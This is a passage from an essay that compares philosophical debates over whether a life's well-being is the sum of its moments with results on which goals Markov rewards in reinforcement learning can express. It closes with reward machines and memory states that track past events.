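King himself rejects even the weaker principle. Hersch and Weltman discuss his example of Frances, an artist whose work deals with poverty, in *A new well-being atomism* (2022). In one possible life she goes through a period of poverty and dissatisfaction, and in the other her parents support her while she researches poverty. King thinks the first life is better, although it contains less well-being.

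Separability in Broome's sense doesn't guarantee that the value of a whole is a sum of values assigned to its moments. Suppose we value three weeks at the total of their scores, minus half the size of every fall from one week to the next. This is a simple way to represent the idea that losses are bad in themselves.

| First two weeks | Value if the third week is 5 | Value if the third week is 1 |
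|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 5, 2 | 10.5 | 6 |

A better week always raises the value, so the weak condition holds. But which start is better depends on the third week, even though the same third week follows both. No sum of separate values for the three weeks could produce this result, because the third week's value would cancel out of the comparison.

The textbook chapter *Separability* calls the stronger condition strong separability. It requires that when two histories differ in some periods and match in the rest, the matching periods never affect which history is better. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that this is what a sum needs. If someone can rank all histories consistently, and at least three periods matter, then a sum of separate values can represent the ranking if and only if it is strongly separable. (There is a further technical condition when the number of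 possible histories is uncountably infinite.)

The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups of periods are each separable from the rest, then under mild conditions so are their union, their overlap and the part of each outside the overlap. For a five-week history, we can therefore check each pair of neighbouring weeks instead of every group of weeks. Loewenstein and Prelec's museum visitors failed this kind of test when a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday changed their plans for the first and third.

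Even strong separability gives us only

W = V₁(w₁) + V₂(w₂) + … + V_T(w_T)

in which later weeks might count double, or the move from 4 to 5 might count for less than the move from 1 to 2. *Separability* therefore adds a condition called stationarity. If one history is better than another, it must still be better when we put the same extra day at the start of both and move everything else back by a day. The two conditions together give

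W = V(w₁) + δV(w₂) + δ²V(w₃) + …

This has the same form as the return in reinforcement learning, with δ as the discount factor. The additive view also requires that δ equal 1 and that each moment count for exactly its level of well-being.

The chapter doubts that rational people must have separable preferences. Someone may want a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so how much she wants one on Thursday depends on whether she had one on Wednesday. Wine is one of the things that produce well-being, and Broome accepts that such things interact across time. The value of a tetanus injection, for example, depends on when you had the last one. A counterexample to separability of times has to involve well-being itself, after we have counted Thursday's wine as less enjoyable.

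A bonus for improvement can conflict with the additive view and still satisfy strong separability. In the simple formula for Kamm and Glasgow's view, the bonus depends only on the last level minus the first, so it just shifts weight from the first period to the last. The levels in between don't affect the bonus, so someone who suffers a collapse and fully recovers gets the same bonus as someone whose life never changed. Anyone who thinks the path between the two ends also matters needs a more complex rule, such as one that counts losses more heavily than gains.

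### Changing what a moment is worth

Dorsey (2015) tries to keep the value of a life as a sum over its moments by letting an event's relations to other times affect how good it is when it happens. He imagines a person who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and somehow wins the Heisman Trophy, American college football's highest award. The win would be good for this person, but less good than for a player who had worked for years to get it. Dorsey thinks the player would be better off at the moment of winning. He also thinks that O. J. Simpson's win did him less good at the time because it set up his public downfall.

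On this view, lifetime well-being can still be a sum even if relations between events matter as much as Velleman thinks they do. Dorsey acknowledges that the two views can rank lives identically. They differ in where they put the value, as in the café table.

James Brown replies that Dorsey has shown too little, because relations that affect momentary well-being might also contribute directly to the value of the whole life. The additive view needs the stronger claim that they contribute only through momentary well-being. Brown suggests that someone might defend this claim because it is simpler or because it avoids counting the same value twice, but he thinks it leads to two problems.

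If a moment's value depends on its relations to later events, there must be retroactive welfare effects, in which later events change how well someone fared earlier. Suppose an athlete wins a trophy after years of training. A year later, the win has made them arrogant, and they behave so badly at an anniversary party that they lose all their friends. On this view, the athlete may have been much worse off at the moment of winning than anyone could have known. Brown finds this implausible, since we should be able to say how someone is doing now without waiting for the rest of their life.

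Later events could change the value of an earlier moment without backward causation. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares this to the way later events can make a liar of someone who has already spoken. He objects that such retroactive effects conflict with our ordinary judgements. If a man had a hard youth and later achieved everything he had hoped for, we might say that his adulthood made up for his youth, but we wouldn't say that his youth hadn't been so bad after all.

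Dorsey accepts retroactive effects but says his argument doesn't depend on them. On his account, the athlete still gets the value of winning at the moment of winning, and later events only help determine how much value that is. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the athlete's well-being at that moment still depends on the party.

An additive theorist has a better reply, which is to assign the relational value only to the later event. The second café can be worth 45 instead of 40 because it redeems a failure, even though the failure stays just as bad. Similarly, the party can be especially bad for the athlete because it spoils an earlier triumph, without making the triumph any less good at the time. Brown assumes that the relation must change the value of both events, but nothing in the café case requires this.

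This reply is unavailable when the person has no later moments. Hersch and Weltman discuss Dorsey's example of Albert, a physicist who dies a year before he would have finished his life's research. His student Joan completes it for his sake. If this makes Albert's life better, the additive theorist must say that he benefited either before Joan completed the research or after he was dead.

Brown's other problem concerns the rising and falling lives that started the debate. If their momentary scores leave out relational value, adding it gives the rising life a higher total, so the example no longer compares lives with equal totals. If the scores already include it, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good, and we have to give up the judgement that the rising one is better.

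Someone could say that the totals were equal only before we adjusted them for relations. Brown allows this, but rightly objects that the example then presupposes Dorsey's view and can't be used to support it. Still, the dilemma is a bigger problem for the shape-of-a-life hypothesis than for the additive view, because an additive theorist can say that the rising life seems better because it contains more momentary well-being than we first thought.

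### Looking back and looking ahead

Hersch and Weltman take this approach and try to avoid retroactive effects. They divide momentary well-being into three parts. The discrete part is whatever is good or bad for the person at that moment, apart from the other two. The retrospective part depends on how the moment looks in light of what has already happened. The expectational part depends on what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen later.

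Their example is a scientist who wins a Nobel Prize but gets little pleasure from it, because she might be too surprised to enjoy it and too modest to dwell on it afterwards. The prize can still benefit her from then on, because her past contains the work that earned it. She doesn't have to think about that work, as long as the prize can be seen in light of it. Similarly, they think Frances's later career goes better if she has lived through poverty. They conclude that we can't change the slope of a life while keeping its total fixed, because changing the order of events changes what people can look back on and look forward to.

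The drawback is that actual outcomes can't affect the value of any earlier moment. If Albert's project fails through a fluke after his death, his life is no worse for it. An athlete's training has value to the extent that she can expect it to help her win, even if she then loses. Hersch and Weltman compare this to investing, where it would be unreasonable to fire a banker because a sound investment failed through bad luck. The comparison works well for whether the training was a sensible choice, but is less convincing about whether it turned out to be worthwhile for her.

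They also claim that each moment's value still depends only on that moment, since it is a present fact about the scientist that she did the work. But if that counts as a present fact, so does every fact about the past, and the claim excludes almost nothing. They answer that the value comes from the present possibility of making the comparison, and that anything else that made the comparison possible would work equally well. In that case, a café owner with a convincing false memory of an earlier failure might gain as much from her success as one who really had failed. If Hersch and Weltman deny this, they accept that the value depends partly on the real past.

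The duration of retrospective value is also a problem. On this account, the prize benefits its winner from when she receives it until she dies. At one unit a year, someone who wins at 40 and dies at 80 gets 40 units, and someone who wins at 70 and dies at 80 gets 10. This favours early success, but the account was meant to explain why people prefer a life that rises. It could be changed so that the benefit fades quickly or late successes get a larger yearly amount. But if the yearly amount were adjusted to the number of years the winner actually had left, it would depend on the future.

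### Why a sum always exists

If the value of a step may depend on the past, we can turn any valuation of histories into a sum. Suppose U assigns a value to every partial history, where h₀ is the history before anything has happened and h_t is the history up to step t. Credit each step with the change it makes:

c_t = U(h_t) − U(h_{t−1})

When we add the credits, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

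c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T = U(h_T) − U(h₀)

This is a telescoping sum. Bowling and colleagues used the same construction to turn a utility function on histories into rewards. Every history has the same starting value, so the total credit ranks complete histories in the same order as U.

We could value each part of the café owner's history as if her life had ended there. Her life is then worth −10 after the failure and 35 at the end, so the failure gets −10 and the later years get 45. The later years get all of the extra 5, and nothing changes retroactively. Or we could value each partial history by how good we expect her whole life to be. If that is 30 at the start, 20 after the failure and 35 at the end, the failure still gets −10, but the later years get only 15. These credits sum to 5, the difference between 35 and 30. Both methods rank lives in the same order, but they assign different amounts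 to the later years.

The construction works for any U. U can depend on redemption, on kept promises, or even on whether a life has a prime number of birthdays. So if an additive theorist claims only that some credits add up to the value of a life, Velleman can agree.

Velleman explains this using egg rolls. Suppose one egg roll is worth 5 to you and two are worth 8, which is less than twice the value of one. The marginal values, 5 for the first and 3 for the second, must still add up to 8, because we got the 3 by subtracting 5 from 8. Now suppose plum sauce is worth 1 alone, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth 9. The egg roll's marginal value is 5 if you get it first and 8 if you get the sauce first. The meal is the same either way, so neither number measures what an egg roll is worth in itself.

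Kauppinen acknowledges this about his own theory. He adds up the narrative values of events, but as Hersch and Weltman quote him, the result "is not atomistically additive", because an event's value depends on what happens at other times. A pianist's practice session, for example, has no fixed value that carries over to a life in which the concert never takes place. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues more generally that additivity is significant only when both the whole and its parts could exist independently. Success after a particular failure doesn't meet this condition, because it can't exist without the failure.

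Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts, even when we find the parts by dividing up the whole. He thinks we judge how someone is doing at a moment in the context of that moment, much as we judge her finances without considering her health. Adding such judgements ignores how the things they describe interact. He compares this to calling someone doubly unusual for having red hair and a hot temper, when the two might tend to go together. On his view, a person has real interests both in individual moments and in her life as a whole, and neither can be calculated from the other.

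In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble takes the more radical position that lifetime well-being is the only genuine kind, so there are no levels of momentary well-being to add. If he is right, the additive view is false, but it is also hard to say what we mean when we tell a friend that she is doing better than last year.

### When dispersion is justified

Broome uses the term "dispersion" for treating a value that seems to belong to a whole as belonging to its parts. He thinks each case needs its own justification. If biodiversity is valuable, for example, we could divide its value into shares and count each share as part of somebody's well-being. That would be only a formality unless biodiversity were good for each of those people. It would also not help us work out the total, since we would need to know the total before we could divide it.

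Telescoping credits fail this test, because we calculate them from the value of the whole. Dorsey's trophy example does better. In it, we judge how good the moment of winning is, and many people will think that the player who earned the trophy is doing better than the one who wandered in. This gives some independent support for adding redemptive value to a later success.

The extra value of a life that overcomes failure is much harder to assign to the earlier failure than to the later success. Cullity (2005), reviewing Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose life was better for him because he triumphed over adversity. Broome suggests that completing a project can make the work towards it good for a person at the time. Applied to Mandela, this would mean that being sent to prison made him better off while he was there. Cullity finds this hard to accept, and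 suspects that we would only be distributing our judgement of the whole life among its moments. An additive theorist might say instead that prison was less bad for him than it seemed, but she would still need some reason for this besides how his life turned out.

Broome's test case is the value of living longer. He imagines two populations in which exactly two people are alive at any time, and everyone is equally well off. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, one person at any time has a three-year life and the other has a one-year life. Six people share twelve years of living in the first population, and eight people share them in the second. Setting aside any value in equality, Broome thinks that anyone who values longevity must prefer the first population. But at any one moment the two populations look the same, with two people alive who are equally well off.

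We could try to disperse the value of longevity by counting the length of a person's life as part of her well-being throughout it. At any moment this adds 2 + 2 in one population and 3 + 1 in the other, so the totals are still equal. Counting only the years she has left doesn't help either. That adds L²/2 over a life of L years, so six two-year lives add 12, and six one-year lives and two three-year lives together also add 12. Broome's explanation is that people with longer lives are alive at more moments, so we count them more often.

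This doesn't refute the additive view of a single life. Cullity reports that in *Weighing Lives* Broome tentatively treats lifetime well-being as a sum, then values a population by how far each person's total exceeds a fixed neutral level. If each year is worth 1 and the neutral level is 1, the six two-year lives are worth 6 in total and the other eight lives are worth 4, so the six lives rank higher, as Broome wanted.

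We could disperse that result by spreading each person's neutral level evenly over her life. Someone with a one-year life would lose 1 per year, someone with a two-year life ½, and someone with a three-year life ⅓. The population with two-year lives would then be better at every moment. So dispersion can give the right answer here, as Broome admits arbitrary methods can. But we have no reason to think that a person with a one-year life is faring worse on an ordinary afternoon by exactly the amount this method subtracts.

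Broome doesn't think we lose much by giving up such assignments, because to make a decision we only need to compare whole outcomes. Suppose an epidemic that always kills a tenth of the population strikes a country of a million people in two successive years. The first outbreak kills 100,000 people and the second kills 90,000. Preventing the first would save only 90,000 lives, since the second would then kill 100,000. A government deciding whether to pay for prevention needs to know that difference, but not how many deaths to assign to each year. Likewise, if the café owner could choose between a second café and living on her inheritance, she could compare 35 with 30 without settling when the extra 5 would arrive.

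## What a reward without memory can express

The designer of a learning agent, unlike the café owner, usually has to decide when value arrives, because the agent gets a numerical reward at every step. If each reward can depend only on the latest step, the rewards can't represent some rankings of histories.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected total of a numerical reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. It can't be proved or refuted until someone specifies what counts as a goal and what a reward may depend on. If a goal is one fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 whenever it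 doesn't. But a designer who could write down the whole rule wouldn't need to train an agent.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

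- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

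People have questioned all of these axioms except perhaps transitivity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that involve incomparable values, and some philosophers think justice and mercy are incomparable. But none of the four axioms mentions time. Someone who cares about the shape of a history can satisfy them all by giving every whole history a number and maximising the expected value of that number.

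### The axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues call their fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history that starts with t and continues with A. The axiom holds that for every step t, and all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The fractions are probabilities, ~ means "is exactly as good as", and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. When γ(t) is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. On the left, heads gives you t followed by A, and tails gives you B. On the right, heads gives you t followed by B, and tails gives you A. The axiom then requires you not to care whether t comes before A or before B.

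In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t in front of two histories, A and B, can shrink the difference in their utilities, but it can't reverse that difference or create one between histories of equal utility. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. This is the usual return, built up one step at a time.

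Values about shape conflict with this axiom. Suppose someone's weeks are low (L), medium (M) or high (H), worth 1, 2 and 3. She values a history at its total minus the gap between its best week and its last week, because she dislikes ending below her best. MM is worth 4, and so is HM, which has a total of 5 but ends one point below its peak. If we put a high week in front of each, HMM is worth 6 and HHM is worth 7. Adding the same first week to two equally good histories has made them unequal, which no choice of γ(t) allows.

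Her preferences are still coherent, since they satisfy the other four axioms. Bowling and colleagues also show that independence implies what they call sequential consistency, which means that when part of a possible history becomes certain, the ranking of its continuations doesn't change. So she can make a plan that depends on how the first week goes and still want to follow it in the second week.

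### Two small proofs

We can see the same limit without the axioms in an example with two weeks, each either low (L) or high (H). Suppose a high first week is a benefit if the second is also high, so HH is better than LH. Suppose also that a high first week is no benefit if the second is low, because it only gives the person something to lose, so HL is no better than LL.

Suppose a sum of weekly scores fits these judgements, with v₁ scoring the first week and v₂ the second. Since HL is no better than LL,

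v₁(H) + v₂(L) ≤ v₁(L) + v₂(L)

Cancelling v₂(L) leaves v₁(H) ≤ v₁(L). Adding v₂(H) to both sides makes HH no better than LH, which contradicts the first judgement. If HL and LL are equal, the first week can't matter, so HH and LH must be equal too.

Giving later weeks more weight doesn't help, because the scores here can already be any numbers. The extra weight would be enough for someone who only prefers rising to falling. If L is worth 1, H is worth 2 and the second week counts double, LH is worth 5 and HL is worth 4. The difficulty arises only when the value of one week depends on what happens in another, so that the preference isn't strongly separable.

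This proof has a gap, because a Markov reward may also depend on the next state. A reward for moving from the first week to the second could depend on both weeks and so fit all four histories. To close the gap we need a third week, and the person who dislikes ending below her best provides an example.

| History | Total | Best week minus last week | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HML | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| LMH | 6 | 0 | 6 |
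| HMH | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| LML | 4 | 1 | 3 |

HML and LMH have a combined value of 10, while HMH and LML have a combined value of 11. Suppose we reward each move from one week to the next. HML contains the moves HM and ML, and LMH contains LM and MH. Together, HMH and LML contain the same four moves in the same positions. In each pair, one history also starts high and the other low, and one ends high and the other low. Any reward on adjacent weeks must therefore give the two pairs the same total, whatever the discount factor.

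The totals matter when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of HML or LMH has an expected value of 5 for her, and an even chance of HMH or LML has one of 5.5, so she prefers the second gamble. An agent with a Markov reward would be indifferent between them. Without gambles, a reward of 1 for HM, 2 for MH and 0 for the other moves would match her ranking of the four histories.

Both proofs assume that how much a week counts doesn't depend on what came before it. Bowling and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the discount vary with the step. Suppose the reward is −1 for a low week and −0.6 for a high week, and the second week counts in full after a high week but half after a low one. HH then scores −1.2, LH −1.3, LL −1.5 and HL −1.6, which fits the judgements in the first proof. The values in the table also become possible if the last week counts for a third more after HM than after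 LM, so in both cases the discount carries information about the past.

A varying discount can change how much the future matters but not which future is better. Suppose the same person is in a medium second week. For the third week, she can have another medium week for certain or gamble on a 60% chance of a high week and a 40% chance of a low one. If her first week was high, playing safe gives her 6 and gambling gives her 6.4 on average, so she should gamble. If her first week was low, playing safe gives her 5 and gambling gives her 4.8 on average, so she should play safe. An agent whose state records only the current week is in the same state in both cases, so a Markov reward gives it no reason to choose differently, even if the discount varies.

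### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task that a designer might set an agent. She might specify a set of acceptable policies, each of which should be better than every policy outside the set. She might rank policies more finely, for example as great, good or bad. Or she might rank histories of a fixed length, which lets her ask the agent to reach a goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer goal within twenty. For each kind, they found an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can express.

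"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. The state records which square the agent is on, but not which way it has been going. No Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A simpler example has the structure of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A cook should salt the soup once, either at the start or at the end, but the cook's state records only the stage of cooking. Let s₁ and s₂ be the rewards for salting at each stage, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for not salting. The two good policies earn s₁ + n₂ and n₁ + s₂. Salting twice earns s₁ + s₂, and never salting earns n₁ + n₂. The rewards of the two good policies add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't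 both earn more than both bad ones.

In another of their counterexamples, which is less worrying, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies which produce the same histories are equally good. The XOR task satisfies that assumption but violates their axiom about time.

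Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists. The designer needs to know the environment, though. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

To see how common the problem is, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The problem was worse when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, and less severe when they only had to beat the rest and didn't all have to be equally good. So the counterexamples aren't rare among random tasks. But these results don't show how often people's actual goals are impossible to express, since nobody chooses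 goals by picking policies at random.

In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. It slipped sideways 35% of the time, and the designer wanted it to be extremely cautious near the fire. The algorithm produced a Markov reward that expressed this preference, and the agent trained on it learned one of the two acceptable policies exactly. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's policy was slightly different from the acceptable ones on average over 50 runs.

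### Balance, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate looked at more practical goals in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one.

Their first result is that a single Markov reward can express a combination of an agent's objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. This excludes maximising whichever objective is doing worst, except in special cases. Suppose a calendar program assigns each of two weekends to work or family, and its user cares about whichever gets less time. Spending one weekend on each is worth 1, in either order, and spending both on the same one is worth 0. As with the soup, the two balanced plans together must earn the same total reward as the two unbalanced ones, so no Markov reward can give both balanced plans a higher score than both unbalanced ones.

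Recent work on such objectives keeps a running total of rewards. *AETDICE* (2026) adds this total to the state and rewards each action according to how much it changes the final value. The total is unnecessary if the final value is a weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) shows that an agent that bases its choices on accumulated rewards has to keep receiving rewards after training ends, unless it always reaches a given state with the same total. A running total also isn't enough for most values about shape. For example, the rising and falling histories have both accumulated 15 after five weeks, so the total can't distinguish them.

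Skalse and Abate's second result concerns risk. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent such caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a function of another reward's return. The proof ranges over every sequence of states and actions, including some that may be impossible in a particular environment. If the environment branches like a tree and the original reward is zero once the agent reaches a tip, a Markov reward's return can equal any function of the original return, because only one path leads to each tip.

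They also discuss instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the instruction makes no real difference. Memory wouldn't solve this, since even a perfect record of what the agent did can leave out what else it could have done.

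Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit can violate both the independence and continuity axioms. Someone who regards those axioms as requirements of rationality may conclude that the fault lies with the goal, and that we shouldn't want to express it. That objection doesn't apply to values about shape, which can satisfy both axioms.

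Researchers have also relaxed an axiom to represent absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity and replaces the single reward with a list of rewards in order of priority. The agent compares options on the first reward and turns to the second only to break ties. This can represent an outcome so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any amount of ordinary benefit. It could also represent Abe's refusal to break his own promise however many other people's breaches he would prevent. But the paper keeps the requirement that past events don't affect preferences about the future, so its lists of rewards still can't represent someone whose choice in a medium week depends on whether the week before was high.

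### Combining objectives with different discount rates

Even objectives that each have a Markov reward can require memory when we combine them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can work or play each day. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

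| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan is again to play that day and work from the next day on. The person therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

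Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the combined preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility, that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences held tomorrow, and that the combined preference ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the combined preference must discount the future at the same rate as each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different rates.

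His solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after each day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68, while working straight away is worth 2.70, so the person starts work as planned. The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective, which is far less than its whole history.

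The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine the plan for every later day. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period, and suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade. In one version of the example, the person gradually comes to value occasional play. With a moderate amount of fading, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.200 of never playing again. Mathematics can't determine whether early preferences should fade, or how fast.

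### Other ways to state a goal

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer could use a different kind of objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and works out, for every pair, whether either can express everything the other can. Several popular options, including reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward, can each express goals that the others can't. The options at the top of the ordering can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

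One of their results is that any utility function on whole histories, including one that values shape, is equivalent to some function of an ordinary discounted return. For example, if low, medium and high weeks get rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the discount factor is 0.1, the return is 1.23 for LMH and 3.21 for HML, so the digits record the history. A second function can then assign each return any value we like. But this method represents shape only by encoding a complete record of the past in a number, and an agent would find such an objective very hard to learn from.

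Even a utility function on histories can't express some goals, such as making an outcome at least 50% likely while being indifferent to any further increase. This goal concerns the probabilities of histories. If a utility function assigns higher utility to histories with the outcome, making the outcome more likely raises expected utility, even above 50%.

The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, and it assumes a constant discount factor. The first restriction is serious for values about shape, because an agent that can't tell whether its first week was high or low will sometimes choose wrongly in the second, even with the right objective.

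This also limits a more recent proposal. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) trains agents to maximise quantities other than the discounted sum, such as the largest reward or the range of rewards, without changing the state or the reward function. It works because we can calculate many such quantities one reward at a time. The largest reward from now on, for example, is either the next reward or the largest one after that. We can also calculate the value in our three-week example this way, since it is the total minus the largest score plus the last score. But if the state records only the current week, the agent still can't gamble after a high first week and play safe after a low one.

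*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a quantity called a stock to the state and proves that this lets agents optimise objectives they otherwise couldn't. Abel and Ho mention the example of keeping a total within a certain range, which requires an agent to know how close it already is to the limits.

Abel and Ho's survey helps explain why Markov rewards remain standard despite these results. They suit dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Some alternatives in the survey can express more and still allow dynamic programming, so ease of computation doesn't always require a Markov reward. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a broader theory of goals should use.

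Dynamic programming fails in the three-week example because a medium week has no single value. It works again if the state also records the best week so far. If an agent recorded everything, telescoping credits would turn any value of a whole history into a sum of rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies this construction to learned rewards, assuming that the representation distinguishes all partial sequences. A shorter record will merge some different pasts, so the designer has to know which differences the goal depends on.

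## Adding memory to the reward

In the three-week example, an agent can choose correctly once its state also records the best week so far. That extra record is a memory state. The standard way to represent a value about histories is to add to the state whatever information about the past the reward depends on.

### From temporal logic to automata

It is often hard to work out by hand how much of the past a state should record. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated this in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). The designer uses a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, to specify which behaviour to reward, and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state.

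Their logic describes the past with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". We could define an open promise as

open = (not kept and not released) since promised

A program can track whether a promise is open with one yes-or-no variable, without rereading the whole history. The promise is open now if the person has just made it, or if it was open one step ago and nobody has kept or released it since. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) adds variables of this kind, which a program can update from the previous step's values and the current facts.

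The 1996 algorithm lists every combined state and can find the smallest set that works. But n yes-or-no variables already produce 2ⁿ states, so the list soon becomes too long. The 1997 method adds variables without listing their combinations, and relies on the planning algorithm to ignore memory that makes no difference. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If the weather makes every delivery too risky, the planner can ignore when the order came in.

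*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) uses logics designed for finite histories. One of these can describe repeated procedures, such as getting fresh permission before every visit to a restricted area. A program translates each formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads events. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues say it is usually manageable.

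In their basic set-up, the agent earns a formula's reward at every step where the history so far satisfies it. The agent would therefore earn the reward for "Ana has kept her promise" again every day after she kept it. To reward only complete histories, they add a "stop" action and give no reward until the agent takes it. This can change the best behaviour, because the agent gets no credit for a formula that was true earlier but is false at the end.

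### A machine for one promise

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets designers write the automaton directly. A reward machine has a starting state, rules for moving between states, and rules for what reward to give in each. A labelling function identifies which events from a list occurred in the latest step. In the paper's running example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine moves to its second state when the agent picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent delivers it safely.

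A machine for Ana's promise to help Carmen move house needs five stages: none, open, kept, released and broken.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana promises to help | Open | 0 |
| Open | Carmen, or someone acting for her, releases Ana | Released | 0 |
| Open | Ana helps on Saturday | Kept | 0 |
| Open | Saturday ends, and Ana hasn't helped and has no good excuse | Broken | −10 |

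Any other event leaves the stage unchanged. Keeping the promise earns nothing extra, so Ana has no incentive to make promises nobody needs. If we also wanted to reward her for making amends, we would have to add another stage after "broken".

To combine the machine with the environment, we treat each pair of an environment state s and a machine stage u as a single state. If the agent takes action a, the probability of moving to a new pair is

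P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here P gives the environment's own probabilities, L is the labelling function and δ is the machine's rule for changing stage. The machine changes stage in response to what happens in the environment, but doesn't affect how the environment behaves.

Suppose Ana is at home as Saturday ends. If the promise is open, she receives a penalty of 10 for staying there. If she never made it, or Carmen released her, she receives no penalty. As with the borrowed bicycle, the reward is Markov because the state includes the promise's status. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy has the same expected return in the combined process as in the original task, so ordinary learning algorithms can be applied to the combined process. Brafman and colleagues use one automaton for each formula, so a designer can add a second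 promise without rebuilding the first one's automaton.

### Remembering the best week

For the person who dislikes ending below her best, the machine only has to store the highest level so far. With five levels, there are 25 pairs of current level and highest level. Ten of them are impossible because the current level can't be above the highest, so 15 remain. This number stays the same however long the history gets.

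We can now use telescoping credits as the weekly rewards. The first week earns its own score. After that, if the score goes from w to w′ and the highest score goes from m to m′, the reward is

r = 2w′ − w − (m′ − m)

With low, medium and high weeks worth 1, 2 and 3, the history high, medium, low earns 3, 1 and 0. These add up to 4, the value she gives it. (They would no longer add up to her value if we discounted later rewards.)

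The same rewards produce the right choice between a safe medium week and the gamble on a high week (60%) or a low one (40%).

| Current week | Best week so far | Reward for playing safe | Expected reward for gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | High | 2 | 2.4 |
| Medium | Medium | 2 | 1.8 |

The memory state solves the problem that no Markov reward on the current week could, but we then have to ignore everything else about the past. A high week ten years ago has the same effect as one last month, whatever made either one good.

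### Pairing failures with later successes

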